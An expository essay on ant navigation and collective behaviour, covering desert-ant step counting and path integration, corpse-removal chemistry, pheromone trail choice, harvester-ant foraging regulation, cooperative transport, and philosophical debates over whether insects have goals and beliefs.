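A *Cataglyphis* ant that has walked the full length of its home vector without finding the nest walks in widening loops that keep returning to where the search began. It may cover more than a kilometre in an hour and still be returning to that spot. This concentrates the search where the nest is most likely to be. *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* (2006) found that the search also depends on the uncertainty that builds up over the foraging trip. The ant in our example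 starts its search only 5 m from the nest, so the widening loops give it a good chance of getting home.

### Stilts and stumps

The idea that ants measure distance by their steps dates from 1904, but nobody tested it directly until Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf published their experiment in 2006. They trained *Cataglyphis fortis* to walk along a channel to a feeder 10 m from the nest, then caught the ants at the feeder. They lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on stilts made of pig bristles, and shortened others' by cutting them off halfway down the shin. Each ant then received a piece of food and set off for home along a parallel channel with no nest in it. The experimenters took the median of the ant's first six turning points as the place where it expected the nest.

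Each group had 25 ants. The median search distance was 10.20 m for normal ants, 15.30 m for ants on stilts and 5.75 m for ants on stumps.

The ants later returned to their nests and then walked out to the feeder again on their altered legs. When they were tested this time, the ants on stilts searched for the nest at 10.55 m and those on stumps at 10.25 m. This shows that the first result wasn't due to injury or distress, because the same ants judged the distance correctly when they had walked both ways on the altered legs. They didn't have to learn anything about their new legs, because the same number of steps covered the same distance in each direction.

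Measuring distance by walking time would not explain the results. Normal ants walked home at 0.31 m per second, so 10 m took them about 32 seconds. Ants on stilts were slightly slower, at 0.29 m per second, and would have covered only 9.4 m in that time, far less than 15.30 m. The apparent movement of the ground beneath them can't explain much either. In earlier experiments, moving patterns under the ants contributed less than 8 per cent to their distance estimates, and the sand in this channel was too fine for them to see the grains.

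The figures fit step counting less well for ants on stilts than for ants on stumps. A normal stride was 13.0 mm, so an ant takes about 770 strides in 10 m. On stumps the stride was 8.6 mm, and 770 of those cover 6.6 m, reasonably close to the observed 5.75 m. On stilts the stride was 14.8 mm, so 770 strides cover only 11.4 m. The experimenters predicted 14.25 m by assuming that ants on stilts ran faster than normal, since faster ants take longer strides, but that assumption is hard to reconcile with the speeds they measured. The experiment is strong evidence that the ants use their strides to measure distance, but weaker evidence that they add up a fixed amount for each one. The experimenters doubt that ants literally count.

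### Stored vectors and remembered views

An ant can still remember where food is after its running sum has returned to zero. Voegeli and colleagues explain that it keeps the last home vector in long-term memory and can follow the reverse of that vector back to the feeder, even days later.

They tested whether ants could combine two such memories. One channel led 4.5 m from the nest to feeder A, and another, at 45 degrees to the first, led 5.7 m to feeder B. After ten training runs, an ant arrived at A and found the feeder gone and a new channel open. The new channel ran past A, and one direction led to B, about 4.1 m away. The ant had never walked this route, and the channel walls hid all landmarks.

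Of 60 ants, 40 made their first U-turn on B's side. In a control group that knew only feeder A, eight turned on one side and nine on the other. Chance would give half, so two thirds is not overwhelming evidence, but the places where the ants searched are more persuasive. The channel walls hid most of the sky, which distorts the ants' compass by a known amount. The search peaks were closer to where the distorted compass would place B than to its real position. Voegeli and colleagues regard this as the first demonstration in any insect of a new shortcut based on path integration alone. However, the channel limited the ants to two directions, so the experiment doesn't show how accurately they could have aimed on open ground.

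An ant that has stored the vectors to A and B needs only to subtract one from the other to take a shortcut like this. It doesn't need a mental map, though many people had taken such shortcuts as proof of one.

The insect brain seems well suited to such arithmetic. *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* summarises evidence that a region called the central complex compares an insect's current heading with its desired heading, and that cells there represent each direction as a wave of activity. Imagine a ring of cells, each with a preferred direction θ. A vector of length r in direction φ can be stored by giving each cell the activity r · cos(θ − φ). If two such waves are added cell by cell, the result is another wave of the same shape:

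r₁ · cos(θ − φ₁) + r₂ · cos(θ − φ₂) = R · cos(θ − Φ),

where R and Φ are the length and direction of the sum of the two vectors. The cells can therefore add vectors without doing any trigonometry.

*The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* proposes a way to reuse this circuit for finding food. At the feeder, the model stores the current home vector in the connections of a memory cell. When the insect recalls that memory at the nest, the circuit behaves as if the insect were on the far side of the nest from the food, so heading "home" takes it to the feeder. Bumblebees have 15 to 20 cells on each side of the brain that match the anatomy such models predict, and the number of these cells may limit how many places a bee can remember. The match suggests but doesn't show that the cells store home vectors, and most of the detailed evidence comes from insects other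 than desert ants.

Remembered views depend on another region, the mushroom bodies. An ant recognises a view by facing the same way as when it learned it, and *Updating an allocentric goal from lateralised egocentric visual memories* notes that ants dragging heavy food backwards fail to recognise a familiar route. Wehner and colleagues found that an ant near the nest usually moves so as to reduce the difference between its stored view and its current one. They trained ants to find a nest in the middle of three black cylinders, then moved the cylinders twice as far apart. The ants no longer searched in the middle, although a rule like "the nest is at the centre" would have led them there. When the cylinders were also twice as large, so that they looked the same from the middle as before, the ants searched there again, though less precisely. Filippi, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *Lateralised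 memory networks may explain the use of higher-order visual features*, say that the route from the eyes to the mushroom bodies is known, but the form in which ants store views is still largely unknown.

When the view and the vector point in different directions, desert ants often take a direction between the two. *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* describes competing models of how the brain might do this. One model weights each system according to how new the view is and how uncertain the vector is. In another, a familiar view makes the brain store the current heading as a vector, so that both kinds of information are in the same form. How the two systems interact is still an open question.

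### A live ant that smells dead

Some ant behaviour looks much more rigid than navigation. When a harvester ant has been dead for a day or more, the first worker to find the body usually feels it with her antennae, picks it up and carries it to the colony's refuse pile. To find out what triggers this, Wilson, Durlach and Roth (1958), in *Chemical Releasers of Necrophoric Behavior in Ants*, dabbed an extract of dead ants on small squares of paper. Workers carried the squares to the refuse pile. They did the same with treated seeds, which they would normally have ignored or stored.

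On three occasions, the experimenters put the extract on live workers. Nestmates carried these ants to the refuse pile as if they were dead, even though they were moving. The ants folded up their legs while being carried, got up when they were dropped, and walked back to the nest, where nestmates carried them out again. This went on for an hour or two. When the experimenters soaked dead ants in acetone, which removed the chemicals, workers licked and chewed the bodies instead of carrying them out. When the experimenters put extract back on one of these bodies, the workers that had been licking it took it to the refuse pile.

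Wilson and colleagues reported using pure oleic acid, a fatty acid that builds up in dead insects, on paper and other small objects. They did not report using it on live ants, although people often retell the experiment as if live ants were covered in it. Oleic acid was the only pure chemical they tested that produced the response, and they wrote that it did so every time.

Gordon (1983), in *Dependence of Necrophoric Response to Oleic Acid on Social Context*, got a different result with the same species. In 22 trials with four colonies, workers took 45 per cent of the treated papers to the refuse pile but 49 per cent into the nest, as if they were food. The papers usually went to the refuse pile when many of the ants outside were doing refuse work or nest maintenance, and into the nest when many were feeding or gathering in groups. Gordon also put pure oleic acid on live ants. Workers carried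 off 2 of the 15 ants she had chilled beforehand and none of the 9 she had not. The popular version of the experiment mostly failed, although the extract used in 1958 contained other substances that might matter.

This makes the colony's response more flexible, but not necessarily any one ant's. Gordon's explanation is that an ant that finds the paper treats it according to the job she is already doing. A refuse worker might always treat oleic acid as refuse, and a forager might always treat it as food. Gordon did not follow individual ants, so we can't tell from her results whether the same ant changes her response.

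The signal for removal also differs between species. *Alternative Methods of Ant (Hymenoptera: Formicidae) Control* reports that in Argentine ants, the chemicals that trigger removal seem to be present all the time, but other chemicals mask them in a live ant and evaporate after death. These ants therefore recognise a live nestmate partly by its smell. This makes the mistake with live harvester ants look less stupid, since an ant in nature would seldom meet a live nestmate that smelled dead.

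### Simon's ant on the beach

Herbert Simon, who helped found artificial intelligence, used an ant to argue that complicated behaviour needn't have a complicated source. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, he imagines watching an ant walk home across a beach. It climbs a small dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Drawn on paper without a label, its path could be mistaken for the track of a skier or of a boat sailing against the wind. Yet Simon writes that "an ant, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple". He explains that it deals with each obstacle as it comes, and that its path is complicated because the beach is.

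He offers this as an empirical hypothesis. We can test it by giving a machine a few simple rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going round anything too large to climb, and seeing whether it behaves like the ant. The hypothesis could hold however complicated the ant's cells are, because it concerns only how much we must attribute to the ant to explain its path.

The salt pan is a good place to test whether the surface explains the shape of an ant's path, because it has few pebbles or dunes. A desert ant winds about on its way out and walks almost straight back over the same flat ground. If the surface explained the path, the two halves of the journey should look alike. Ants released at the same spot also run different distances, depending on how much of the home vector they have left, when the surface alone should make them do roughly the same thing. And the ant that someone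 carries to its nest entrance runs away from the nest. To predict any of this, we have to know where the ant has been, and we can't learn that from the surface where we release it.

Simon could first reply that he always granted the ant "a general sense of where home lies". This is true, and a sum like (6, 8) is only two numbers, so a desert ant may still be quite simple. But that phrase covers the compass, the step counter and the sum, which explain why the path ends at the nest, while the pebbles explain only its wiggles.

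The second reply draws on Simon's extension of his hypothesis to human thought, where he suggests treating a person's memory less as part of the person than as part of the environment. If we treat the ant's home vector the same way, the salt-pan results no longer count against him. But this defence is too broad, because almost anything an animal has learned could then count as environment. It also fits the home vector badly, since the ant produces that information itself by adding up its own steps. Simon is still right that a complicated path is poor evidence of a complicated animal. The desert ant's straight walk to the wrong place is better evidence of what is inside it.

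### The ant and the thermostat compared

A simple thermostat stores one setting, which someone else chose, and the state of its switch reflects whether the heater was last on or off. It keeps no record of how the room reached its current temperature. A homing ant stores the distance and direction to the nest, which it works out from its own movements. It also stores vectors to feeding places and views of the nest's surroundings.

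A thermostat compares the temperature of its sensor with a set point, and an ant can make a similar comparison. *No Need for a Cognitive Map* describes an ant on its way to a known feeder as continually subtracting its current vector from a stored reference vector, which serves as the set point, until the difference is zero. If the feeder is at (6, 8) and the ant has reached (6, 3), the difference is (0, 5), so the ant has 5 m left to walk north. On the way home, the set point is zero. The ant's comparison gives it both a direction and a distance, while the thermostat's can only turn the heater on or off.

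But the thermostat has one advantage over the ant, because its sensor responds to the air it is heating. It therefore corrects for an open window without detecting the window. While the ant relies on its vector, it can only estimate its distance from the nest from its own walking. It corrects completely for a rock that forces it 5 m to the east, because its legs and compass register the detour, but not at all if a person carries it the same distance. By the test for a controlled variable, path integration therefore controls the running sum, not the distance to the nest. The candle caused the same kind of mismatch between the sensor's temperature and the room's. The ant, however, can fall back on remembered views and a systematic search, which respond to the real nest and its surroundings, whereas the thermostat has no way to detect the candle.

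The thermostat also learns nothing, however long it runs. An ant can learn new feeding places and views, but its learning has limits. Voegeli and colleagues describe experiments in which ants always walked to a feeder by one route but had to start home from a different spot nearby. Even after dozens of trips, the ants never learned to go directly home from that spot. They shifted their home vector, but their vector to the food shifted by the same angle, so each remained the exact reverse of the other. An ant can store new values for these two vectors, but apparently can't learn that the way home is no longer the reverse of the way out.

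## How a colony solves problems that no ant solves alone

A desert ant on a salt pan forages alone and carries the information it needs to get home. In many other species, ants respond to scent marks left by nestmates or to their nestmates' movements. A colony of such ants can find a short route or move an awkward load even when no single ant has worked out how.

### Choosing the shorter of two bridges

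*Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron and Deneubourg, 1989) examines how ants choose between a short and a long branch of a bridge to food. The first ants choose at random because neither branch has any pheromone, a chemical that nestmates respond to. Ants leave pheromone as they walk, and later ants tend to take the branch with more of it. Before long, most of the traffic is usually on the short branch.

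Pheromone builds up faster on the short branch because ants finish the round trip sooner. Argentine ants leave pheromone both on the way out and on the way back. Suppose ten ants enter each branch at once, and it takes one minute to cross the short branch and two to cross the long one. After two minutes, the ants on the short branch have reached the food and come back (if they return the way they went), so ants have walked over the nest end of that branch 20 times, compared with ten for the long branch. An ant that leaves the nest now will find twice as much pheromone at the start of the short branch, though no ant has compared the two lengths.

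Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his collaborators described the choice with a formula. If A ants have already taken one branch and B ants the other, the probability that the next ant takes the first branch is

P(A) = (k + A)^n / [(k + A)^n + (k + B)^n].

The constant k sets how much marking it takes before the choice differs noticeably from chance, and n sets how strongly the choice favours the more heavily marked branch. Suppose k is 20 and n is 2. The first ant takes either branch with probability 1/2. After 30 ants have taken the first branch and 10 the second, the next ant takes the first with probability 50² / (50² + 30²) = 2,500/3,400, or about 0.74.

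*Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)* (Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues, 2012) reports that n = 2 reproduced the results of a bridge experiment, while n = 4 was a better fit for ants in a corridor. With n = 4, the probability in our example would be 0.89. The right value of k depends on the units we use to measure the marks, so 20 is only an illustration.

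The probability of 0.74 is about the same as the branch's existing share of the traffic, which is three quarters. After 300 ants have taken one branch and 100 the other, the share is still three quarters, but the probability is 0.88, so the leading branch's share grows. If n were 1, the probability would be 320/440, or 0.73, which is slightly less than the existing share, so that share would tend to shrink. A colony whose choices follow the formula therefore settles on one branch only if n is greater than 1.

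This seemed to show that each ant reacts disproportionately to small differences in pheromone. To check, Perna and colleagues let twelve groups of 1,000 workers explore an unmarked arena one metre across, and tracked about 600,000 short movements. They couldn't see the pheromone, so they estimated it from how many ants had walked over each spot. They found that an ant turns towards the more heavily marked side by an angle proportional to

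(L − R) / (L + R),

where L and R are the amounts of pheromone ahead of it on the left and right. With 30 units on the left and 10 on the right, the ant makes half of its largest average turn, and it does the same with 300 and 100. A single ant's response is therefore proportional, as if n were 1.

The disproportionate choice comes from the ants' unsteady walking. Their random errors in direction are about 35 degrees, roughly as large as the largest average turn. Ants approaching a fork therefore spread out in a bell curve around the direction they are turning towards. If the pheromone shifts this curve slightly to the left, much of its tall middle crosses to the left of the fork, and many more ants end up on the left branch. When Perna and colleagues simulated a bridge with ants that followed the proportional rule, about 70 per cent of them settled on one branch. The formula with n = 2 therefore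 gives a good description of where ants end up, but not of how each ant responds to the scent. Simulated trails in an open arena were more winding than real ones, so the proportional rule is incomplete too. Real ants may also use path integration to keep straight.

### When the trail traps the colony

If an experimenter adds the short branch only after the ants have established a trail on the long one, the colony mostly stays on the long branch. Suppose 200 ants have used the long branch and none the short one. With k = 20 and n = 2, the formula gives the next ant a probability of 20² / (20² + 220²), or about one in 122, of taking the short branch. Almost all the others add more pheromone to the old trail. If n were 1, one ant in twelve would try the short branch. The disproportionate response that lets the colony settle on a branch therefore also makes it hard for the colony to switch.

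Evaporation weakens the old trail only slowly. Perna and colleagues cite evidence that the synthetic version of the Argentine ant's pheromone loses half its activity in about 30 minutes, while extracts from the ants take about four hours.

The colony's choice also depends on how many ants leave the nest. *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour* describes a bridge whose two branches lead to different food sources. When few ants leave, they choose branches at random. With more ants, a trail forms to one of the sources, and with more still, that source becomes crowded and a second trail forms to the other. The colony's behaviour changes as the number of ants grows, but no ant has to change how it responds to pheromone.

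Army ants depend heavily on trails. Couzin and Franks (2002), in *Self-organized lane formation and optimized traffic flow in army ants*, studied a species whose colonies have up to 200,000 foragers and carry more than 3,000 prey items an hour. They showed how individual ants' movement rules can produce separate traffic lanes that reduce congestion. But army ants sometimes form a circular mill. If a group loses contact with the main column and the ants at the front meet the trail of those at the back, the group starts to walk in a circle. Every lap strengthens the trail, and many of the ants may keep going until they die. Each ant is doing what normally gets it to food or back to the colony, and the trail smells no different from one that leads somewhere.

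### How harvester ants decide how much to forage

Deborah Gordon, who ran the 1983 experiments with oleic acid, has also studied how red harvester ants in the deserts of the American Southwest adjust their foraging. These ants search without pheromone trails for seeds that wind and floods have scattered. The number of ants that go out depends on meetings just inside the nest entrance.

*Interactions with Combined Chemical Cues Inform Harvester Ant Foragers' Decisions to Leave* explains how these meetings reflect the food supply. A forager travels up to 20 metres from the nest, searches alone and comes straight back when it finds a seed, so the length of its trip depends mainly on how long it had to search. If 60 foragers are outside and the average trip takes 20 minutes, three ants return each minute. If seeds become easier to find and the average trip falls to ten minutes, six return each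 minute. The ants inside therefore meet successful foragers more often when food is plentiful, though no ant has timed a trip or surveyed the ground.

Foragers wait in a chamber near the entrance. According to *Interactions Increase Forager Availability and Activity in Harvester Ants*, an ant has a burst of meetings three to eight seconds before it leaves. A returning ant stimulates others to leave only if they can smell both the ant and the seed it is carrying. If experimenters stop foragers from returning for more than four minutes, the number of ants waiting in the chamber falls. *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information* presents a model in which each returning forager changes the probability that waiting ants leave. The model matched the observed rates of departure reasonably well, although the behaviour of real colonies is noisy.

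Dry air also affects foraging. On a hot, dry day, ants lose water while they search for the seeds that supply much of the colony's water. *Regulation of harvester ant foraging as a closed-loop excitable system* proposes that foragers become harder to stimulate after they have been outside in these conditions, so fewer of them go out again. It is fair to say that no ant measures the food supply, but the same claim about dryness would be too strong, because this explanation requires the air to affect each forager. Still, no ant needs to know how dry the day is for the colony as a whole, or how many foragers should go out.

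Colonies differ in how much they reduce foraging on dry days. Gordon found that those that forage less on such days tend to have more offspring colonies, which suggests that natural selection favours this restraint even though it means collecting less food. Her evidence is a correlation across wild colonies, so something else about the restrained colonies might also have helped them.

This regulation works differently from a thermostat. A thermostat uses negative feedback, while the loop at the nest entrance is mainly positive, because more returning ants cause more departures, which later cause more returns. Foraging doesn't increase forever, because trips take time and the chamber runs out of waiting ants. A harvester colony also responds to a disturbance in the opposite way from a thermostat. It sends out more foragers when seeds are easier to find and fewer when they are harder to find,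 whereas a colony keeping its food intake steady would do the reverse. Food intake therefore fails the test for a controlled variable, and it is hard to find anything in the loop that would count as a set point.

### Ants and people in the same maze

A colony and a single ant usually face different problems, so it is hard to say whether the colony is better at solving them. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* suggests testing both with puzzles that experimenters can scale up or down. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, did this with a T-shaped load. The solvers had to move the T through three chambers joined by two narrow slits, and it fit only if they turned it in a particular, indirect sequence.

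The ants were longhorn crazy ants, which are about 3 mm long and often carry large food items together. The experimenters made the T smell of food and placed the maze so that the nest lay beyond the last slit. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), they tested ants alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80, and people alone, in groups of six to nine and in groups of 26. The people pulled a much larger T by handles that measured force. Some human groups could communicate freely, while others wore masks and sunglasses and were not allowed to speak or gesture.

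The blogger Marco Giancotti gives approximate success rates from the study in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*. Very few single ants solved the puzzle. Groups of about seven ants solved it around half the time, and groups of about 80 always solved it given enough tries. About 60 per cent of people working alone solved it in fewer than 13 attempts, as did about 75 per cent of groups of people who could talk, but only about 17 per cent of groups with restricted communication.

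Ants therefore did better in larger groups, while people did worse in groups unless they could talk. People still did better than ants on average, and only the best ant groups overlapped with the worst human solvers. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, told Nautilus in *The collective power of ants* that one person has an easier time with the puzzle than a big group of ants. The researchers' explanation doesn't involve any calculation, although the Weizmann Institute describes the ant groups as acting in a "calculated and strategic manner".

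In the model, an ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest. After about ten seconds, it pulls in whatever direction the load is already moving. A newcomer provides about a seventh of the pull in a group of seven, enough to change the load's course easily, but just over 1 per cent in a group of 80. A large group therefore keeps moving the same way, and when the T-shaped load hits a wall, it slides along the wall until it reaches an opening. Small groups move more like a random walk and get trapped in dead ends.

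Dreyer and colleagues call this persistence a short-term memory. The direction the load was moving a few seconds ago affects which way the ants pull now, even though no ant has to remember it. When people's communication was restricted, groups of them also tended to pull together, but they did so by agreeing on the most obvious move, which was usually wrong in this maze. A person working alone could imagine that move, see that it would fail and try something else.

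However, the ants' persistence has a drawback. In *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size*, ants of the same species carried a food-coated ring on the end of a rod while a robot pushed it about as hard as one or a few ants would. Groups of around 20 ants, a typical size for this species in nature, responded most to a small push. Larger groups were more likely to ignore it. A group of 80 is thus good at following a wall but less good at responding to a newcomer that has useful information about where the nest is.

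That information matters outside the maze too. In *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*, published by CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, Feinerman explains that collective motion helps ants move a load past rocks but would leave them stuck in dead ends if they relied on it alone. They get out because individual ants know the way home, so the colony's success depends partly on the knowledge of its members.

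### Clearing a path for a load the ants haven't met

Crazy ants also remove gravel from the route along which their nestmates are about to bring food, which looks like foresight. To find out what causes this, Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman replaced the gravel with beads 1.5 mm across (*Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, 2025). In most of their experiments, they pinned the food down so that it couldn't touch the beads and leave its smell on them.

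In 25 experiments, the ants moved 292 beads. They mostly took beads about 4 cm from the food on the side facing the nest, carried them about 5 cm and dropped them away from the route. Clearing the beads helps the group but does little for the ant that does it. When the experimenters filled a narrow corridor with beads, a large load took a median of 182 seconds to get through, compared with 13 seconds when the corridor was empty. An ant carrying a crumb took two seconds instead of one. The ants also cleared far more beads when it was useful, removing 259 in four experiments with a large piece of food but only 12 in six experiments with a pile of crumbs.

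In an experiment that Fonio and colleagues coded in detail, only eight of the 18 ants that cleared beads had touched the load. This counts against the obvious explanation that an ant finds the load, realises that it is too big for one ant and prepares the way. They then examined 155 contacts between ants and beads, 72 of which ended with the ant clearing the bead. A researcher who didn't know how each contact ended checked whether another ant had left a scent mark within 2 cm of the bead during the previous two seconds. Another ant had done so in 70 of the 72 contacts that ended in clearing (97.2 per cent). This figure would be much less interesting if marks were just as common before the 83 contacts in which ants left the bead alone.

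Crowding did not explain the clearing. In a smaller sample, ants met other ants a median of 8.5 times in the ten seconds before reaching a bead they cleared, and 10 times before reaching one they left in place.

The marks can also explain why ants clear more beads around large food. Of the ants returning from a large piece of food, 17 out of 22 laid scent marks, compared with 10 out of 42 returning from crumbs. The marks recruited more ants, which laid more marks, so an ant near a bead was much more likely to come across a fresh mark. When the experimenters offered tuna oil, which caused heavy marking but gave the ants nothing to carry together, some ants still cleared beads. Similarly, harvester ants carry a live nestmate out of the nest if it smells dead.

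The evidence that a mark is enough to trigger clearing is strong but not conclusive, because the experimenters watched ants lay marks instead of placing marks themselves, and tuna oil may have changed the ants' behaviour in other ways. The evidence that an ant doesn't need to have met the load to start clearing is stronger.

Of the 167 ants that cleared beads, 42 cleared more than one, and these 42 removed 289 of the 414 beads cleared. One ant cleared 64 in a row. A nearby mark was much less likely to precede an ant's later removals than its first, so the mark seems to start the clearing, which the ant can then continue without it.

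Fonio and colleagues conclude that individual ants do not represent the final goal of the clearing, and that its goal-directedness emerges in the group. They regard the scent marks as representations of the load's possible routes, which are on the ground instead of in an ant's head. Their experiments support the claim about individuals better than the claim about representation. The marks influence where ants clear and where the load goes, but it is not obvious that this influence makes them representations of its route.

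### Whether the colony itself is intelligent

The case for taking colony intelligence literally is that the colony has abilities its members lack. A trail preserves the results of earlier trips after the ants that made them have gone. A moving load keeps its direction even when the ants pulling it change, and the meetings at a harvester nest's entrance combine the search times of many foragers. If a single animal had similar abilities, we would readily call them memory or judgement. In the maze, large groups also solved a puzzle that almost no ant solved alone. Each ant follows simple rules, but this is not a good objection, because each neuron is simple compared with the brain and we don't conclude that brains can't be intelligent.

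Alternatively, "colony intelligence" may be a convenient description of many simple responses. We can predict which branch the ants will use from how they respond to pheromone, how many are walking and how long each branch takes to cross, without attributing any knowledge to the colony. On this view, calling the colony intelligent can even lead to bad predictions. Someone who thought the colony had worked out which branch was shorter would expect it to switch when a better branch appeared, but the ants usually keep using the old one.

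Both sides can accept that the memory in the moving load is real, because it affects what the ants do next and would exist whether or not an observer found it useful to mention. The two sides disagree about whether such abilities amount to intelligence, and the answer depends partly on how well the colony copes with new situations. Colonies adjust to changes in traffic, food supply and weather, but ants have faced these changes for a very long time. Colonies do much worse with a shortcut added late or a smear of tuna oil.

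The researchers assume that the ants in the maze "make no distinctions regarding the geometry of the specific problem" and always follow the same individual rules. Sliding along walls happened to suit this puzzle, and a maze whose walls led away from the exit would probably be much harder for them. A large group of ants is clearly better than one ant at moving a T through narrow slits, but this is a limited skill. The comparison with neurons removes an objection to calling the colony intelligent, but it gives no positive reason to do so, because we call brains intelligent for the range of problems they can solve.

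## What goals an ant has

When a harvester ant carries a seed home, an observer might say she is trying to reach the nest, feed the colony, keep the colony alive, or spread the genes she shares with the queen's offspring. All four descriptions can be true at once, in different senses, and a different observation would count against each.

### Four answers about one forager

A foraging ant has reaching the nest as an endpoint goal, since foragers' trips tend to end there. This claim would be doubtful if she gave up at the first large stone, or if foragers released in new places ended up wherever the slope of the ground led them.

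It is harder to say whether the nest is also a represented goal. If the ant navigates like a desert ant, her running sum records where she is. In the simplest version of the mechanism, she only has to walk in a way that brings the sum to zero, so nothing has to represent the nest as the place to be. An ant heading out to a known feeder is a better example of a represented goal, because she compares the sum with a stored vector that stands for the feeder. If experimenters moved ants to unfamiliar ground and the ants headed straight for the real feeder from the first step, something other than the stored vector would be guiding them.

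"Feed the colony" describes something that happens after a forager's trip is over. To test whether feeding others guides her, we could change the number of ants that need food while keeping everything she meets on her trip the same. Laboratories routinely do something like this. In *Positive and negative incentive contrasts lead to relative value perception in ants*, Wendt, Strunk and colleagues (2019) used queenless colonies of black garden ants and withheld insect food so that the workers would raise no brood. The workers still foraged and laid trails, which suggests that foraging doesn't depend on having larvae to feed. But the workers had gone four days without food themselves, so there were still hungry ants in the nest.

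"Feed the colony" is plausible as a claim about the function of foraging, though evidence that colonies did just as well without the seeds would count against it. But if Gordon is right that harvester ant colonies which forage less on dry days tend to have more offspring colonies, the function isn't to bring in as much food as possible.

An ant probably doesn't represent the goal of keeping its colony alive. In *Ant colonies*, Moffett, Garnier and colleagues (2021) say that a typical ant has about 250,000 neurons and performs about twenty kinds of act, and they argue that no ant can grasp the state of a whole colony. A harvester worker may switch from nest building to foraging when foragers are scarce, but she does so in response to the scents on the ants that pass her. We could test this by changing the scents without changing the number of foragers. If she still responded to the true number,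 she would know more about the colony than Moffett and colleagues think.

The last answer, about genes, comes closest to what natural selection favours. A worker who leaves no offspring can still pass on copies of her genes by helping the queen's offspring, who carry many of the same ones. She doesn't need any idea of a gene to do this. Survival isn't quite the function, because a colony that lived for decades without producing new queens or males would leave no descendants. Evidence that workers' efforts made no difference to how many of their relatives reproduced would count against the answer about genes.

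### What an ant tracks and what she gains by it

In Larry Wright's example, plankton track brightness, but natural selection favoured this behaviour for another benefit, probably safety from predators. Wright allowed that a behaviour's function might either accompany its goal or result from it. Okasha accepts the first possibility but has doubts about the second. If a behaviour leads to a goal, and reaching the goal leads to a benefit that natural selection favours, then natural selection also favours reaching the goal. We choose which step in such a chain to call "the" function partly by convention.

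The forager's behaviour has a chain of effects of this sort. Carrying the seed gets it into the nest, which feeds the colony, which keeps the colony alive to produce new queens and males. People who disagree about which of these effects is the *real* function mostly disagree about where in the chain to stop.

The plankton may not be the cleanest example of the other possibility. If their predators hunt by sight, dim water itself protects them, so brightness is a step in the chain. Ants provide better examples. A harvester ant that removes a corpse responds to its smell, while the colony presumably benefits from getting rid of the corpse. The smell and the corpse normally go together, and experimenters separated them by putting the smell on live ants. Similarly, a desert ant on her way home follows her running sum, but the benefit lies in being at the nest. If someone picks her up and moves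 her, the sum no longer leads her there.

*Nature's Mind* (2005), a blog post on animal minds, discusses the corpse-carrying ants using Daniel Dennett's idea of a "free-floating rationale", a reason that explains a behaviour even though no individual ever had that reason. Removing corpses is good for hygiene, but the ant has no concept of hygiene or death. The post adds that if decay had released a different chemical, ants would probably have evolved to react to that one. A commenter objected that they might just as well have evolved a completely different strategy. This seems a fair limit on how much the idea lets us predict.

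The post also points out that people often want sex without wanting children, so an animal can act on a goal of its own without knowing the behaviour's function. A foraging ant that knows nothing about genes or brood might therefore still want something, such as to be at the nest.

### Carruthers's case for simple minds

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that bees, and probably ants, literally have beliefs and desires. On his account, an animal with beliefs and desires must have some states that carry information and others that set goals, and the two must combine according to their content to select what it does. It needn't speak, reflect on its reasons or be conscious. But the states must be separate items with an internal structure, and they must affect behaviour because of that structure. This is stricter than Dennett's intentional stance, which roughly requires only that we can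 usefully describe the animal as having beliefs.

His next premise is that some insect behaviour is neither a fixed routine nor a habit learned through reward. Path integration is a clear example, because an ant does not need to be rewarded for keeping track of her position.

Carruthers then argues that insects use the same information for different goals. A bee that knows there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive flies that distance north from the hive when she wants nectar, and the same distance south from the nectar when she wants to go home. Carruthers finds it very implausible that she has a separate mechanism for each kind of trip, because by his count she would need at least five, each repeating much the same calculations of distance and direction.

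The remaining premise is that the information and the goals affect each other through their content. A bee's dance in the hive indicates the distance and direction of food, but not what the food is. Carruthers argues that bees must combine distance with value before deciding whether to dance or fly, because they don't dance for even a rich source if it is too far away, and bees watching a dance ignore it if the distance is too great. He is replying to the suggestion that the taste of nectar on a dancer simply switches on a routine for flying to the place the dance indicates.

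He concludes that a bee has a simple mind, with perhaps a few dozen kinds of desire and a few thousand possible beliefs. His detailed argument is about honeybees. He extends the conclusion to other navigating insects but doesn't try to prove that it applies to them.

Desert ants supply some of the missing evidence. An ant's vectors to and from a feeder stay exact reverses of each other, even when the way home is no longer the reverse of the way out. This is a limitation, but we would expect it if the ant keeps a single piece of information and uses it for both trips. The ants' shortcut from one feeder to another also helps Carruthers answer a common objection to crediting insects with structured thoughts, which is that they can't recombine the parts freely. A bee may know where two nest sites are from the hive, for instance, but never represent where one is from the other. Carruthers replies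 that people also never think many of the thoughts available to them, such as that mountains are harder to eat than rocks. The ants that took the shortcut seem to have used the relation between two places other than the nest.

The premise about combining distance with value looks weaker. A bee could follow a rule such as "dance if s − c · d > t", where s is the sweetness of the food, d its distance, and c and t fixed numbers. This rule combines distance with value without requiring anything with the structure of a belief. To support Carruthers's conclusion, the evidence has to show that the bee can use the same stored information in several such decisions, so the conclusion depends mostly on his previous premise.

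The contrary view is that insect behaviour is too rigid to involve beliefs and desires. Carruthers himself describes an Australian digger wasp that builds a tower over her burrow, with a bell at the top to keep out parasites. If someone buries the tower while she is still building it, she keeps adding to it. If someone buries it after she has started on the bell, she doesn't notice, and finishes a bell that is useless because it lies half on the ground. If someone drills a small hole in the neck of the tower, she builds a second tower and bell on top of the hole instead of repairing it.

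Carruthers agrees that the wasp has no idea what the tower is for. But people also sneeze and cough by fixed routines, and nobody concludes from this that people have no beliefs. One rigid behaviour doesn't show that all of an animal's behaviour is rigid. The same point applies to Okasha's remark that a honeybee doesn't really want anything. He makes it while discussing why workers eat other workers' eggs, and he may well be right about that behaviour, but that doesn't show he is right about a bee choosing where to forage.

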